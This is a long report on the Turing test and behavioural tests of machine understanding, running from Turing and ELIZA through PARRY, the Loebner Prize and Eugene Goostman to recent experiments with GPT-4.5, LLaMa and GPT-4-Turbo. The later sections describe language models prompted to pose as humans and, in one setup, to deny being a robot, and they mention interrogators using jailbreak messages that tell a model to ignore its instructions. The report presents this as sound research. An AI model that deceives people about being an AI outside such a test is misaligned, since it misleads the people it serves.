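# Can tests of behaviour show that a machine understands? The Turing test, benchmarks and the view from cognitive science

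## What did Turing propose, and what was his test meant to show?

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of the theory of computation, described it in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. It is the best-known behavioural test, meaning one that judges a system only by its outputs. School examinations, chess matches and the question sets companies now use to compare AI systems are also behavioural tests. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1950s over how much any such test can show about what produces the answers.

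For most of that time the argument was hypothetical, because no machine could hold a conversation. Language models can, and some now pass versions of the test. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values rather than on hand-written rules. Engineers train it first to predict text, then to answer, reason and act on instructions. The idea of generating English from statistics is as old as the electronic computer. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* recounts how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imitated English by sampling sequences of letters and words from random pages of books.

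Much of the disagreement about such systems comes from confusing intelligence, understanding and consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Understanding is a grasp of what something means or how it works, good enough to explain it, draw consequences from it and apply it to a new case. Consciousness is felt experience, such as feeling pain. This report covers intelligence and understanding, and discusses consciousness only where someone's argument depends on it. Turing wrote mostly of "thinking" and used the word more or less interchangeably with "intelligence".

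### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, most likely by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with this one.

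The players communicate in typed text, ideally by teleprinter, so the interrogator cannot see or hear them but can raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, adds 34,957 to 70,764 and gets 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

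Taken literally, Turing's description has the machine pretend to be a woman, and a few scholars read it that way. Most think the machine has to pass for a human being of either sex. The text supports this second reading, since a few pages later Turing has a man play the machine's human competitor. In his 2004 introduction to the paper, Jack Copeland still uses the original game, in which a man poses as a woman, as a baseline for scoring. The machine does well if it fools interrogators about as often as the man does.

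Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Later writers have often mistaken this forecast for the rules of the test. A machine could fulfil it while losing seven games in ten, though an interrogator guessing at random would be right only half the time. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion Turing was more cautious, saying it would be at least a hundred years before a machine succeeded with no restriction on the questions. He also described another format there, in which the members of a jury question one hidden player at a time.

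Turing's 1950 paper does not fix the length of a game, the number of games or a pass mark. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, finds commentators using three different scoring rules: the 70 per cent figure, whether the machine is taken for the human more often than chance, and the comparison with the man-woman game. A machine could pass by one rule and fail by another. Commentators also disagree about the "average interrogator". Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, takes the phrase to mean the pooled verdict of many judges, whereas Proudfoot takes it to mean a person with no expert knowledge of machines.

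### What would a pass show?

Passing the test could be necessary for intelligence, meaning that whatever fails is not intelligent, or sufficient, meaning that whatever passes is. A more modest claim is that a pass is good evidence of intelligence, which other evidence might outweigh. Critics of the test have attacked all three claims, often without saying which one they meant.

Turing did not think a machine had to pass his test to count as thinking. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this a very strong objection, and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the imitation game well. The idea that failure disqualifies a machine still recurs. *Passing the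 Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), for example, holds that we must admit a machine that fails does not think. People often complain that the test is unfair to intelligent creatures that cannot, or will not, chat as we do, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, this complaint has force only if passing is supposed to be necessary.

Turing also did not define thinking, although his biographer Andrew Hodges and the philosopher Ned Block both credit him with a definition. In the 1952 broadcast, quoted in Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that he did not want to define thinking and that, if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

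It is harder to say whether Turing thought passing was sufficient for thinking. He called success in the game a "criterion" for thinking, which Copeland reads as a claim of sufficiency. Copeland compares it with breathing, since anyone who breathes unaided is alive, though a person may be alive without doing so. But he limits the claim to the actual world. An unthinking machine could conceivably pass by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored table. This possibility refutes the claim that no unthinking thing could conceivably pass, but not the claim that none will, provided that nobody can build the table. The restriction is sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that ruling out the table does not rule out other ways of faking intelligence.

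The philosopher James Moor defended the game as an inductive test in a 1976 paper and again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). In his view, a pass under rigorous conditions is evidence that justifies us in inferring intelligence, but new facts can overturn the inference. We would withdraw the verdict, for example, if we learned that a person had been working the machine by remote control. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree and attributes this view to Turing himself, on the grounds that his forecast is already about probabilities. Confidence should then rise with the length of the games, the skill of the interrogators and the number of trials.

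How much a pass should raise our confidence that a machine is intelligent depends on how much likelier an intelligent machine is to pass than an unintelligent one. If the interrogator is credulous and has only five minutes, both may be about equally likely to pass, and we then learn little from a pass. The difference ought to be large when suspicious experts play long games, unless an unintelligent method can also hold up under long questioning. Playing more games of the same kind would not expose such a method.

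Proudfoot objects that Moor treats the test as a measure of some hidden property and doesn't say what intelligence is, though Turing had views on this. In a 1948 report he called intelligence an "emotional concept", and wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on what the thing is like. The same report contains a forerunner of the imitation game, in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is another weak player or a person working through a written program by hand. Proudfoot builds her own view on these remarks, and clarifies and defends it in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022). On this account, intelligence is like colour, if being red means looking red to normal observers in normal light. A computer thinks if it strikes an average interrogator as intelligent in the real world,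 with no limit on topics. This would explain why Turing wanted a judge, a human rival and concealment, when a set of problems would have measured the machine's behaviour more directly.

But Turing adds in the 1948 passage that two people may disagree about the same object because one of them has worked out the rules of its behaviour. That sounds at least as much like a remark about how people come to attribute intelligence as about what intelligence is. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, likewise cites the passage as proof that Turing knew how readily people imagine intelligence in a machine.

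Gonçalves makes the larger claim that the game was a thought experiment and never a design for a practical contest. Turing kept changing the players and conditions during the paper, which would be a fault in an experimental protocol but is natural in an illustration. He had been content to use chess as the test until 1949, when two critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, insisted on language. He proposed the conversational game as a concession to them. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, pioneers of artificial intelligence, took the idea as a statement of their field's problem and never considered staging it. Gonçalves adds that a program written to trick judges would not have qualified, because in 1951 Turing described rigging a machine's education to produce a result fixed in advance as "a gross form of cheating". Turing's friend Robin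 Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, also remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy.

However, Turing himself wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes "the experiment" to mean building a machine that learns. But Turing also considered the suggestion that one might recruit interrogators and compile statistics straight away. He agreed that this would be easy, but set it aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. The earlier *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) also treats the game as a thought experiment, and cites the physicist Ernst Mach's observation that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones. So it seems most likely that Turing meant the 1950 paper as an argument for its own day and left the experiment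 for later.

### Jefferson's sonnet and other minds

Geoffrey Jefferson (1949), professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing worked, had already rejected output alone as proof that a machine equals a brain. In *The mind of mechanical man*, an address to surgeons, he said that a machine would first have to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. According to the notes of a discussion that both men attended, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson accepted that the respiratory system is mechanical but not that the mind is.

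Turing replied that on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, which hardly anybody accepts. We have only other people's conduct to go on, yet in daily life we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected that most of his opponents would accept his test rather than give up this convention.

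Turing's second argument, which gets less attention, was that examiners already play the game, without the third player, when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined such an examination of a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that the line would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to it, the machine replies that by a winter's day one means a typical one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call its performance "an easy contrivance".

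In *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays denied that Jefferson had to choose between solipsism and accepting the imitation game as a test. Mays argued that we can know other minds indirectly without holding that behaviour is all there is to know about them. He took Jefferson's point to be about causes. A sonnet may come from feeling or from a bank of relays, and questioning the writer does not settle which.

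Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, explains the basis of our indirect knowledge of other people. When a person reports a pain, we also know that the speaker has a nervous system like ours, has a body that can suffer the injury described, learned in childhood what pain is by having it, and belongs to a species in which pain helps survival. Each fact supports the inference from the words to the pain. None of these facts holds for a machine, so its behaviour is the only evidence we have.

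The difference weakens Turing's comparison, but how much depends on the mental property at issue. Shared biology matters a great deal for pain, which is a conscious state, but less for understanding. A student who understands and one who parrots both have human bodies, childhoods and ancestors, so an examiner has to tell them apart by their answers. Shared humanity still helps, because examiners know from experience how students fake knowledge and can choose follow-up questions that expose it. They have no such experience with a new kind of machine. The lack of shared biology removes one reason to believe that the machine understands, but it is not evidence that it doesn't.

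### Behaviourism and cognitive science

Mays also accused Turing of behaviourism, and the charge has persisted. John B. Watson announced behaviourism as a programme for psychology in 1913, and B. F. Skinner later carried it on. Psychologists were to study stimulus and response, which an observer can record, and leave out inner states. Some philosophers went further and held that having a mind consists in behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. Turing's paper does not commit him to that doctrine. He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but thought we could answer his question without solving it first. Konigsberg makes the narrower accusation that Turing, by treating behaviour as enough, decided what kind of evidence would count, and that the people who design tests for AI systems have followed him ever since.

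Psychology itself dropped the restriction. From the late 1950s, psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others developed what became cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that forms internal representations and carries out operations on them. They still relied on behaviour, but looked at more than whether answers were right. Konigsberg gives the example of an experiment, published in 1971, in which Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two were the same object at different angles or mirror images of each other. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of angle between the figures. If they had been comparing lists of features, a larger angle would have been no reason to take longer. The delay, which a count of correct answers would have missed, made sense if people were turning one figure in the mind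 until it matched the other.

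## What happened when early programs were put to conversational tests?

People began holding typed conversations with computers in the 1960s, about fifteen years after Turing's paper. For the next five decades, the programs that did best in these conversations relied on rules and replies that programmers had written by hand. A few still convinced some judges that they were human. We know a good deal about how these programs worked, so we can compare the judges' verdicts with what produced the replies.

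### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. The user typed a sentence at a terminal and the program typed an answer. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the method in full. The program scans the sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has templates for taking a sentence apart, and each template has rules for building a reply from the pieces. The keywords and rules make up a "script", which is separate from the program, so people could also write scripts in Welsh and German.

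Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA swaps the pronouns as it reads, which gives "I are very helpful", and looks up the templates for the keyword "you". The first template requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The next requires "I are" with anything before or after it, so it matches, and ELIZA splits off "very helpful". The reply rule puts a stock phrase in front of those words, and ELIZA types "What makes you think I am very helpful". It would do the same with any other words in that position, whatever they meant. The next time this template matches, ELIZA uses another reply from the list to avoid repeating itself too soon.

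If the user's sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program had stored an earlier sentence containing the word "my" and used it because "Bullies" contained no keyword, though a reader may well take the question for insight.

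ELIZA's best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users made the same allowance for ELIZA and credited it with background knowledge and reasoning ability that they had supplied themselves.

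Some users of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test", but he gave no count of these users and asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. Other users wanted to be alone with the program, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* suggests. In a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the records of the conversations. A person can confide in a program without taking it for a human, much as people confide in a diary. The term "ELIZA effect" now covers both reactions and means the tendency to read intelligence or understanding into a computer's output on very slight evidence. Researchers who test language models still sometimes include ELIZA as a baseline.

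Weizenbaum concluded that it is easy to create and maintain an illusion of understanding. He thought this was dangerous because people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output. For him, the crucial test of understanding was whether the subject could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, not whether it could keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum also pointed out that ELIZA worked by concealing its failures to understand, whereas a program meant to learn from its users would have to reveal them so that people could correct it.

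Weizenbaum was willing to call ELIZA's script, loosely, a model of some aspects of the world. For example, the script ranks the word "everybody" above "I", so when someone types "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA responds by asking who in particular the user is thinking of. The rule rests on the sensible hypothesis that people who say "everybody" often have one person or event in mind. But the hypothesis was Weizenbaum's, and the program could not work out when it applied.

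His paper opens with the remark that once we explain a program, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks "I could have written that". Explaining ELIZA gives a good reason to withdraw credit for intelligence, because it shows that the replies did not depend on what the user's words meant. A different explanation might have shown that they did. Withdrawing credit just because a program has been explained might seem unfair, since any program would lose it that way. Gonçalves describes a related habit, the "AI effect", in which people say that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it and then decide that it never did.

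### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford's computer science department, and his colleagues built PARRY to simulate the thinking of a paranoid patient. The program embodied their theory that such patients are always on the lookout for humiliation and attack. It classified each remark the interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or, by default, neutral, and then adjusted three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger and a physical threat raised fear, while a neutral or kindly remark lowered the numbers. These numbers and the topic determined which list of prewritten sentences the reply came from. A weak version of PARRY was merely suspicious, and a strong one had delusions about the Mafia.

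In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether experts could tell the program PARRY from real patients. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. The researchers then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interviewee was a computer model, and asked them which one it was. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right and 20 wrong. Of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question, 32 were right.

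Both results are consistent with guessing, but also with a modest ability to tell the difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36 to 66 per cent correct. The conditions also helped the program. According to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), only three patients took part, one of them six times, and an assistant retyped any misspelled question before PARRY received it, because the program could not handle spelling mistakes. The judges who had to identify the machine could only read interviews that others had conducted. Colby and Hilf said that in an ideal test, judges who knew both psychiatry and computing would conduct the interviews, and that their program would not pass it.

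Comments recorded during the interviews show how the persona hid the program's failures. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY why it had brought up the underworld, it asked what information he had on the underworld, and he took this as evasiveness of a kind common in paranoia. When he asked whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, it replied that no one has any power over gangsters. He noticed that this did not follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He was treating a failure to process the question as a symptom, which was sensible because he had no reason to suspect a machine.

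Weizenbaum answered with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that needed only a typewriter with no computer attached and responded exactly as he said a patient would, "not at all". The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but it shows that imitating a condition requires no ability if the condition excuses every failure to respond.

Colby's group had already run an experiment close to the parody. They built RANDOM-PARRY, a version that picked its replies at random from PARRY's sentences. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts, each paired with one from a real patient, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 identified the machine correctly and 35 did not. *Validation* concludes that a test which such a poor model can pass must be weak.

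The same chapter reports a better use of the transcripts. The group asked psychiatrists to rate the replies on separate scales, such as bizarreness, mistrust and failure to understand language, and this time differences appeared. On the scale for thought disorder, the random version averaged 5.94 out of 9, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. Colby (1974) cites these figures in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* against the charge that canned sentences alone explained the program's performance. The ratings were based entirely on what the interviewees typed, so the transcripts had always contained evidence that separated the three, but asking "which is the machine?" had failed to reveal it.

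In *Ten Criticisms*, Colby also considers the complaint that PARRY was a conjuring trick, because people who saw it answer a few questions well assumed that it could answer many others. He replies that the program modelled being paranoid, being a patient and being a person, and that it did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it lacked knowledge. He accepts the objection that similar behaviour need not come from similar mechanisms, calling it a truism. In his view, a model offers a plausible guess about hidden processes, which further tests can make more or less credible. So even the people who ran the PARRY tests did not regard a pass as proof that the program worked as a patient's mind does.

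### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, began funding an annual contest based on the Turing test. He reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass in full, with a smaller prize each year for the best entry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that planned the first contest, and Weizenbaum was a member. The committee knew that no existing program had any chance in an unrestricted conversation, so it limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

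Shieber (1994), who was a referee at the event, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten members of the public served as judges at the Computer Museum in Boston. They were due to talk to six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each, but equipment failures removed two of the people, and the organisers cut the conversations to about seven minutes to suit the press. Each judge ranked the eight remaining hidden participants from least to most human and marked where in the ranking they thought the machines ended and the people began.

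On average the judges ranked both humans above all the programs, but five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. Two made the same mistake with another entry by Colby, and one did with a simulated seven-year-old, for a total of eight mistakes in sixty judgements of programs. Three judges also took a woman who was discussing Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew more about Shakespeare than the judge thought any human would. Such judges apply their own idea of what a machine is like, and a player can be taken for a machine just as easily for knowing too much as for talking nonsense.

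Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It used much the same methods as ELIZA and often garbled them. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds, it typed a stock remark about the weather and then repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed. Shieber observes that whimsy is a style rather than a topic, and that people expect irrelevant answers in it. Nonsensical replies therefore did not count against the program, while replies that happened to fit counted in its favour. He calls this "PARRY's finesse" and thinks Weintraub deserved to win for finding it.

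At the press conference Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating the same question several times, but the rules allowed neither. The scoring could also cause mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two players were human, and exactly two were, so a judge who took one of them for a machine had to classify a program as human to make up the number. Robert Epstein, who organised the event, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

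Shieber objected mainly to having a prize at all. He compared it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer established in 1959 and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977. He argued that the Kremer Prize worked because it had a clear purpose and set a task just beyond the technology of the day. The Turing test, in his view, was so far beyond any program that the contest rewarded tricks, and improving those tricks would never lead to a machine that could really converse.

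Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose had been to develop the test itself. He wrote that scholars had discussed it for decades but nobody had taken steps to carry it out. This overlooks the PARRY experiments, though those used transcripts and not live questioning by judges who knew what they were looking for. His answer still has some merit, because people learned things about running such a test from the failures of 1991 that they had not learned from forty years of commentary. The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995, and Loebner (2003) challenged critics to explain how the contest then differed from what Turing had described.

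But Loebner changed what counted as success. In an email, Loebner (2001) recalled that after the whole prize committee resigned, he required the winner of the full prize to handle sound and images as well as text. He believed that Turing had meant the test to be more general than people recognised. Turing's paper gives little support for this requirement, since it proposes communicating by teleprinter. After the change, a program that met the earlier standard could fail without being any less capable.

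In 1995 Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to withdraw his "stupid prize", and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised the test itself in a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful", whose arguments Shieber (2004) summarises. They argued that the test gives only a pass or a fail, so a team whose program fails does not learn what to improve. They also argued that its goal is something nobody needs, since the world already has plenty of human intelligence. Their third objection was that the standard changes as people gain experience. By 1995 people could easily unmask programs like ELIZA that would have been convincing twenty-five years before.

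Gonçalves replies that Hayes and Ford read a thought experiment as though it were a plan for a laboratory. That may defend Turing, but it does not defend anyone who runs the test or builds machines to pass it. The complaint about guidance is sound when applied to the bare verdict, and Colby had made the same point about PARRY. But his separate rating scales suggest a remedy, because they showed where the program fell short and by how much. The argument about experience is harder to answer, because a pass measures a machine against the judges of a particular year, who had their own ideas of what machines could do.

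### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. It held five-minute text conversations at the Royal Society in London, and ten of the thirty judges (33 per cent) took it for a human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 per cent.

That figure, 30 per cent, is what remains after subtracting the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, which was never a rule for passing. The program clearly failed the stricter rule that judges must do no better than chance, because two-thirds of them were not fooled. The result that headlines reported as a historic pass was just above a threshold the organisers had chosen.

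Critics also objected to the persona. The program's developers had picked the boy's age so that he could claim to know anything but could plausibly be ignorant of a great deal. The simulated seven-year-old in Boston had relied on the same excuse. This boy was also writing in a foreign language, which excused odd grammar and misunderstood questions. A longer conversation would have made the persona less convincing, since a judge can forgive a child for one strange answer but will begin to wonder after ten. In five minutes of typing, with a witness who keeps changing the subject, a judge may have time for only a few good questions.

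These episodes give no evidence that such methods could fool a determined judge. Shieber reports that computer experts could readily tell the Loebner programs from the people, and Weintraub knew at once how to expose his own program. An interrogator could have exposed ELIZA with Weizenbaum's own criterion, by telling it three facts and asking what followed from them. Turing's imagined examiner does something similar when he presses the machine on why a winter's day would not do in the sonnet. None of these programs would have got through that conversation by asking a therapist's questions or claiming a child's ignorance.

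The record is therefore strong evidence against treating a few minutes of successful imitation as a sign of understanding, but it does not count against Turing's more demanding examination. It also does not justify dismissing every later system as another ELIZA. Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules, so we know that its replies ignored the meaning of what people typed. Anyone who makes the same claim about another machine needs evidence about how it produces its answers, or questions that make it fail in the same way.

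## What does it show that language models now pass the Turing test?

Language models have now met the standard that Eugene Goostman failed to meet, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. Jones and Bergen first showed this experimentally in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They posted their results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026. Their transcripts also record what the interrogators asked and why they decided as they did, which matters as much as the score for interpreting a pass.

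### Five minutes with two witnesses

Jones and Bergen used the three-party form of the test, with one person and one machine as the hidden witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. Games lasted at most five minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

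The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played under two sets of instructions, or prompts. The shorter prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and details that the human players would know. The longer one also told the model to adopt the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. An older model, GPT-4o, played with the shorter prompt only, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA also played. The win rates below are the percentages of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

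| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Scientists normally look for a difference, but a machine passes in this sense when interrogators can't tell it from a person. Interrogators who clicked at random would produce the same result as a perfect imitation, because every machine would win about half its games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators picked the real person in 77 per cent of ELIZA's games, so they were paying attention, and five minutes was usually enough to catch a poor imitator.

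The check doesn't fully remove the problem, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. On Prolific, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 without its persona were right in 44 of 76 games, or 58 per cent. That is not significantly better than guessing, so under the rule the model passed with that group. With about forty more games at the same rate, it would have failed. LLaMa's result with the students is uncertain for the same reason. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much more certain, since it beat the human witnesses by a wide margin in both groups, and random clicking can't produce a win rate of 73 per cent.

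Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new people from Prolific and games that always lasted fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 150 games, which is only just significantly above chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

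Jones and Bergen think the models' need for a persona doesn't undermine the pass. Every program runs on somebody's instructions, including ELIZA's script, and a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They do find it significant that the short prompt was not enough. The models had been told the task and could play a suitable persona when given one, but did not come up with one on their own.

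### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), though some said only that they could tell.

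Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak" (a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them). Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather and about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer these easily because people have written so much about them.

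One of the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts was that a witness did not know something. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because it had made an error. Turing foresaw part of this when he said that his machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, but he was thinking of one skill in which machines were too good, whereas a language model has to withhold most of the information it could give to pass as human.

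This changes the purpose of a persona. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that a prompt from an earlier experiment by the San Diego group, which also described a slangy young person, strongly resembles Eugene Goostman. But Goostman's age and nationality excused answers that made no sense, and GPT-4.5 had little need for that excuse. Its persona mainly hid a polished style and a range of knowledge that would have marked it as a machine.

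### A stricter test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and her colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tried to follow Turing's text more closely than anyone before them. Their interrogators sat in a laboratory with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and could take as long as they liked. The researchers also ran Turing's original man-woman game as a baseline for scoring. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the machine, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts about machines.

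The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of the 37 interrogators identified it. In 37 games between a man and a woman, only 16 interrogators (43 per cent) identified the man. Copeland regards the comparison between these two rates as Turing's own rule, and by that rule GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. GPT-4.5 with its persona would have passed easily, since interrogators identified it in only 27 per cent of games, though that study used different interrogators and a different setting.

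Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit stops interrogators from examining the players properly. Their own games with the machine lasted about fourteen minutes on average. But the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, so their data give little support to the idea that the extra time helped interrogators identify GPT-4-Turbo. The models also passed in Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted about as long as Temtsin and colleagues' average game.

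The format explains some of the disagreement with earlier claims that GPT-4 had passed. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the San Diego group had each interrogator talk to a single witness for five minutes. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, which looks less like a pass beside the 67 per cent for real people. An interrogator who talks to a person and a machine side by side can compare them directly, which makes the test harder for the machine to pass.

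The difference between the results of the two three-party experiments is most likely due to the model and its prompt together. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5. Its prompt had it play a student at Canterbury, answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and deny being a robot if asked. A student who writes formally but ungrammatically in a casual chat would seem odd. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, but a language model can't control when its reply arrives unless the surrounding software delays the message, as Jones and Bergen's did. In their experiment, GPT-4o with only the short prompt lost 79 per cent of its games, which shows how much such choices matter. Separating the causes would require running a newer model with a well-chosen persona under the New Zealand rules.

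The failure showed that people with no special knowledge could spot a capable language model almost every time if its manner was wrong. It did not show that GPT-4-Turbo was less intelligent than its human rivals. The judges in Boston who mistook a woman for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare had not shown that she was less intelligent either.

### Could a machine fake having lived a human life?

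The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, that no machine would pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. He accepted that a machine which passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test would fail every intelligence except the human kind. He imagined islanders who have seen only one species of flying animal, the seagull, and who decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and most birds would fail this test.

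French's argument depends on mental associations too quick and slight for people to notice, which he called subcognitive. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word a little faster if they have just seen "bread". We build up such associations by living with a human body in a human culture, and they influence our answers even to questions nobody has thought about before. French suggested asking the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place. These questions have no correct answers, but people's ratings tend to agree. An interrogator could put them to a sample of people beforehand and see which witness came closer to the average ratings. A machine with no human past could not work out the typical ratings, and nobody could write rules for all of them in advance.

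People leave traces of these associations in what they write, which weakens the assumption that only living a human life can supply them. Peter Turney made this reply in 2001, in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*. He answered sample questions from French by counting how often words appeared near each other on some 350 million web pages, and the answers were much like those a person might give. His program had no body or childhood and couldn't hold a general conversation. Language models learn from far more text and pick up far subtler patterns in it.

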